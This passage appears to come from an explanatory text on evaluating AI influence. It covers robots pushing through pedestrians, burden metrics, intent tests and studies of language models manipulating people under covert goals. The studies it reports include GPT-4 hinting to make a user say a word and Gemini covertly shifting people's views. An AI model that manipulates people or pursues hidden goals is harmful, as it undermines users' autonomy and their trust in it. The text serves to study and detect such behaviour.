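Here a is the action the agent took, ã stands for each action it could have taken, and aⱼ is what another agent j does next, given sⱼ, the situation as j sees it. D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The formula compares j's behaviour after the actual action with j's average behaviour over all the actions the agent could have taken.

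That average depends on how often the agent takes each action, which matters when the purpose is to detect bullying. Suppose a pedestrian steps aside 90% of the time if a robot drives at them and 10% of the time if it waits. The table shows the robot's influence in bits when it drives at the pedestrian, calculated first with the formula and then by direct comparison with waiting.

| How often the robot drives at people | Influence by the formula | Influence compared with waiting |
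|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.53 | 2.54 |
| 90% of the time | 0.04 | 2.54 |
| Always | 0 | 2.54 |

The formula assigns zero influence to a robot that always bullies, because the robot never does anything else to compare the bullying with. Comparing the bullying with a fixed default instead avoids this problem.

Even a well-measured influence does not prove coercion. A polite "excuse me" that works 90% of the time would score the same as driving at the pedestrian. Jaques and colleagues designed their formula as a reward to encourage cooperation. In one of their games, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, which gave a second agent information about apples it could not see. Groups with this reward collected more apples in total than groups without it.

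Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also influence others in uncooperative ways. They consider influence through messages safer, because a listener that learns only from its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. This argument is less reassuring when the listeners are people, who may not find out for years whether advice was good.

Testers cannot rerun an encounter with a real person. They can randomly choose which encounters get the default action and compare the averages, but they will not know which individuals would have behaved differently.

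### Measuring the burden on other people

Whether influence does harm depends partly on who slowed down, went out of their way or gave something up. Ordinary safety measures can miss this. *Prediction-for-CompAction* (2024) simulates pedestrians lining up at a narrow door. A robot designed to assume no cooperation goes around them, while one designed to rely on cooperation pushes through in almost a straight line. The pushing robot was not significantly less safe, but it significantly increased the pedestrians' effort.

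*PopNavShift* (2026) measures burden mainly as delay. For each pedestrian j,

ΔTⱼ = Tⱼ(with robot) − Tⱼ(without robot)

where both runs use the same scene and the same pedestrians. It reports the average delay and also the average among the worst-affected tenth. The second figure matters because a robot can concentrate its burden on a few people. If 18 pedestrians each lose 0.1 seconds and two each lose 6 seconds, the average delay is only 0.69 seconds, but the worst-affected tenth lose 6.

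This measure averages only over pedestrians who finish both runs, so testers should separately count anyone the robot blocks until time runs out. The comparison also includes the effect of the robot simply being there. To judge how the robot behaves, testers can compare it with one that follows the default policy.

Measuring only delay misses people who take a longer route but hurry. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (2024) runs each scene with and without the robot's effect on pedestrians and compares their paths using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, if neither can turn back. Because both can pause, the distance ignores timing. If a pedestrian stops for five seconds and then continues along the same path, the Fréchet distance is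 zero, so testers need to measure both delay and Fréchet distance.

Neither measure would detect much if a pedestrian jumped out of the way and walked on. *A Study in Zucker* (2023), an experiment with real participants and small service robots, adds a measure of the time until two bodies would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. It treats anything under 1.5 seconds as potentially dangerous, partly because people take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to react. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second towards someone standing 1.5 metres away is 1.25 seconds from hitting them. The measure flags that moment even if the person then leaps clear, whereas a penalty based on distance can miss it.

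Testers can also measure how a robot and the people around it share the work of avoiding each other. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) estimates each party's share and tests the measure with 20 simulated people in a 10-by-10-metre square. A robot that ignored everyone had a share of zero. One that could sense only one metre ahead had a typical share of 3%, and one that followed the same kind of rule as the pedestrians had 33%. The short-sighted robot avoided imminent collisions, so a count of crashes would overstate how much it did to avoid people.

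None of these measures can determine whether someone yielded freely. A pedestrian may be happy to wait ten seconds for a robot carrying medicine, and someone who has stopped using a street because of the robots does not appear in the data. The check proposed earlier for merging cars comes closer to measuring coercion, because it tests what the agent does when the other person refuses.

### Testing for intent

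A clumsy robot and one that has learned to push people aside can cause the same delays. Developers need to know which they have, because a cut removes the reason to push but doesn't make a robot less clumsy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test based on behaviour.

As in the earlier definition of deception, an agent intends an effect if guaranteeing that effect would remove its reason to act as it did. Someone who waters plants to make them grow intends the growth, because they would stop watering if the plants were sure to grow anyway. If someone burns down their garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys a neighbour's car, the loss of the car is a side effect, because they would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

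A tester can check whether an agent intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it ran to the end anyway, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end, which means it had intended to get the coin.

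The beeping robot would be fairly easy to test in this way. The tester could start a scene with people already turning out of its path and see whether it still beeps. The robot has to be able to see them moving, since otherwise it wouldn't know that the path will clear. Driving at people is harder to test because it also takes the robot towards its goal, so it would keep going once the path was clear. The tester would have to offer two approaches of equal length, one aimed at the person and one beside them.

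The method also works on language models, with some care. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and it began to drop hints. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana first, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. The apple case is a control, which shows that GPT-4 had not stopped hinting merely because the user's message was different.

In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence also named the explosive, as well as guaranteeing that the user knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were until it saw the name, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

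The test can also miss intent. An agent with two reasons for pushing people may keep pushing when the tester removes only one. A model that flatters out of habit will keep flattering when it has nothing to gain, so the test would classify the effect as unintended even though it could still do harm.

The results also help check the graph. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward, the same condition that applies to an instrumental control incentive. If the developers' graph has no such path but the agent changes its behaviour once the outcome is certain, either the graph lacks an arrow or the agent has learned to pursue something other than the reward its developers had in mind.

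### Testing language models for manipulation

One manipulation test is not enough for a language model. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, June 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks, including bargaining, debating, selling a faulty product and sorting someone's email under a hidden instruction to bury certain topics. The instructions for each task ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it.

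The models did not consistently rank in the same order for manipulation across tasks. On the first five tasks, the average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Four of the ten pairs had negative correlations. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. With only six models, any single correlation is very uncertain, but a strong general tendency to manipulate should have produced an average well above zero. Developers who have cut one influence path therefore can't assume that a model that scores well on one task will score well on the others.

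Zaman and colleagues also found little effect on manipulation in the four tasks where they only told the model what it would be graded on. A penalty built into the scoring of the bargaining game had a much larger effect. This limits what developers can learn from using prompts to test intent. If they tell a chatbot that the user has already submitted a rating and it keeps flattering the user, it may have ignored the statement. The study did not measure whether the models realised they were being tested, and the other parties were models or scripts.

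*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine experiments that measured the effect on people. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the US and India, first gave their views on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of shifting their views in one direction, while others read cards that leaned one way. Everyone then gave their views again and could act on them, for example by donating part of their bonus to a cause.

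In the policy conversations, 8.8% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was given only the goal, and 30.3% did when it was also told to use them. Both versions changed people more than the cards did on most measures, but the two did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, and the results for India usually differed from those for Britain and the US.

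In the experiment with hidden aims described earlier, Shen and colleagues also ran existing automated checks for manipulation and persuasion on their 1,035 conversations. Only a rating of overall persuasiveness tracked how far people's beliefs had moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor substitute for measuring changes in people's beliefs, though it can still reveal disrespectful tactics that fail.

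Belief change is an ambiguous sign of manipulation, because good arguments change beliefs too. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers ordinary persuasion as well as manipulation. Shen and colleagues recorded beliefs only right after the conversation, so they cannot say whether the changes lasted.

Neither study tested a cut. To do that, developers could train two versions of the same model, one with the influence path and one without, and randomly assign people to one or the other. Neither version should have a hidden goal, since the test is meant to show what training taught the model to do unprompted. The developers would then compare how much people's beliefs and choices changed, and ask them some weeks later whether they were glad of the change.

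### After release

A model can pass all these tests and still become manipulative later if it keeps learning from its users. Their ratings, clicks and conversations reflect how the model has already affected them, so training on this data can restore the influence path.

Developers therefore have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the model, change its reward, give it memory or start choosing versions by how users react. The unit tests for hidden incentives described earlier are useful here because they check the training method itself and are easy to rerun. Developers can also track the reliance gap across versions, since a growing gap suggests that the agent is coming to depend on people's responses. They can keep a random group of users on an older version for comparison, although earlier versions may already have influenced those users.

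Checking for rare harms takes far more data than most of these experiments collect. If each trial independently causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so a tester who sees no harm in n trials can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. For example, the cautious robot in Santjoko and colleagues' experiment reached its goal in all 1,250 runs among people who made way, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.24%. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 crossings a day would fail about 24 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

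The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. In the therapy experiment described earlier, the model harmed mainly the 2% of users who were vulnerable to influence. A random sample of 300 conversations would include only about six with such users. If none of the 300 went wrong, the overall failure rate would be below about 1%, but the rate among vulnerable users could still be as high as 39%. Testing 300 conversations with vulnerable users would lower that limit to about 1% if none of those went wrong either. Each retrained version needs a new count, because the earlier trials tested a different model.
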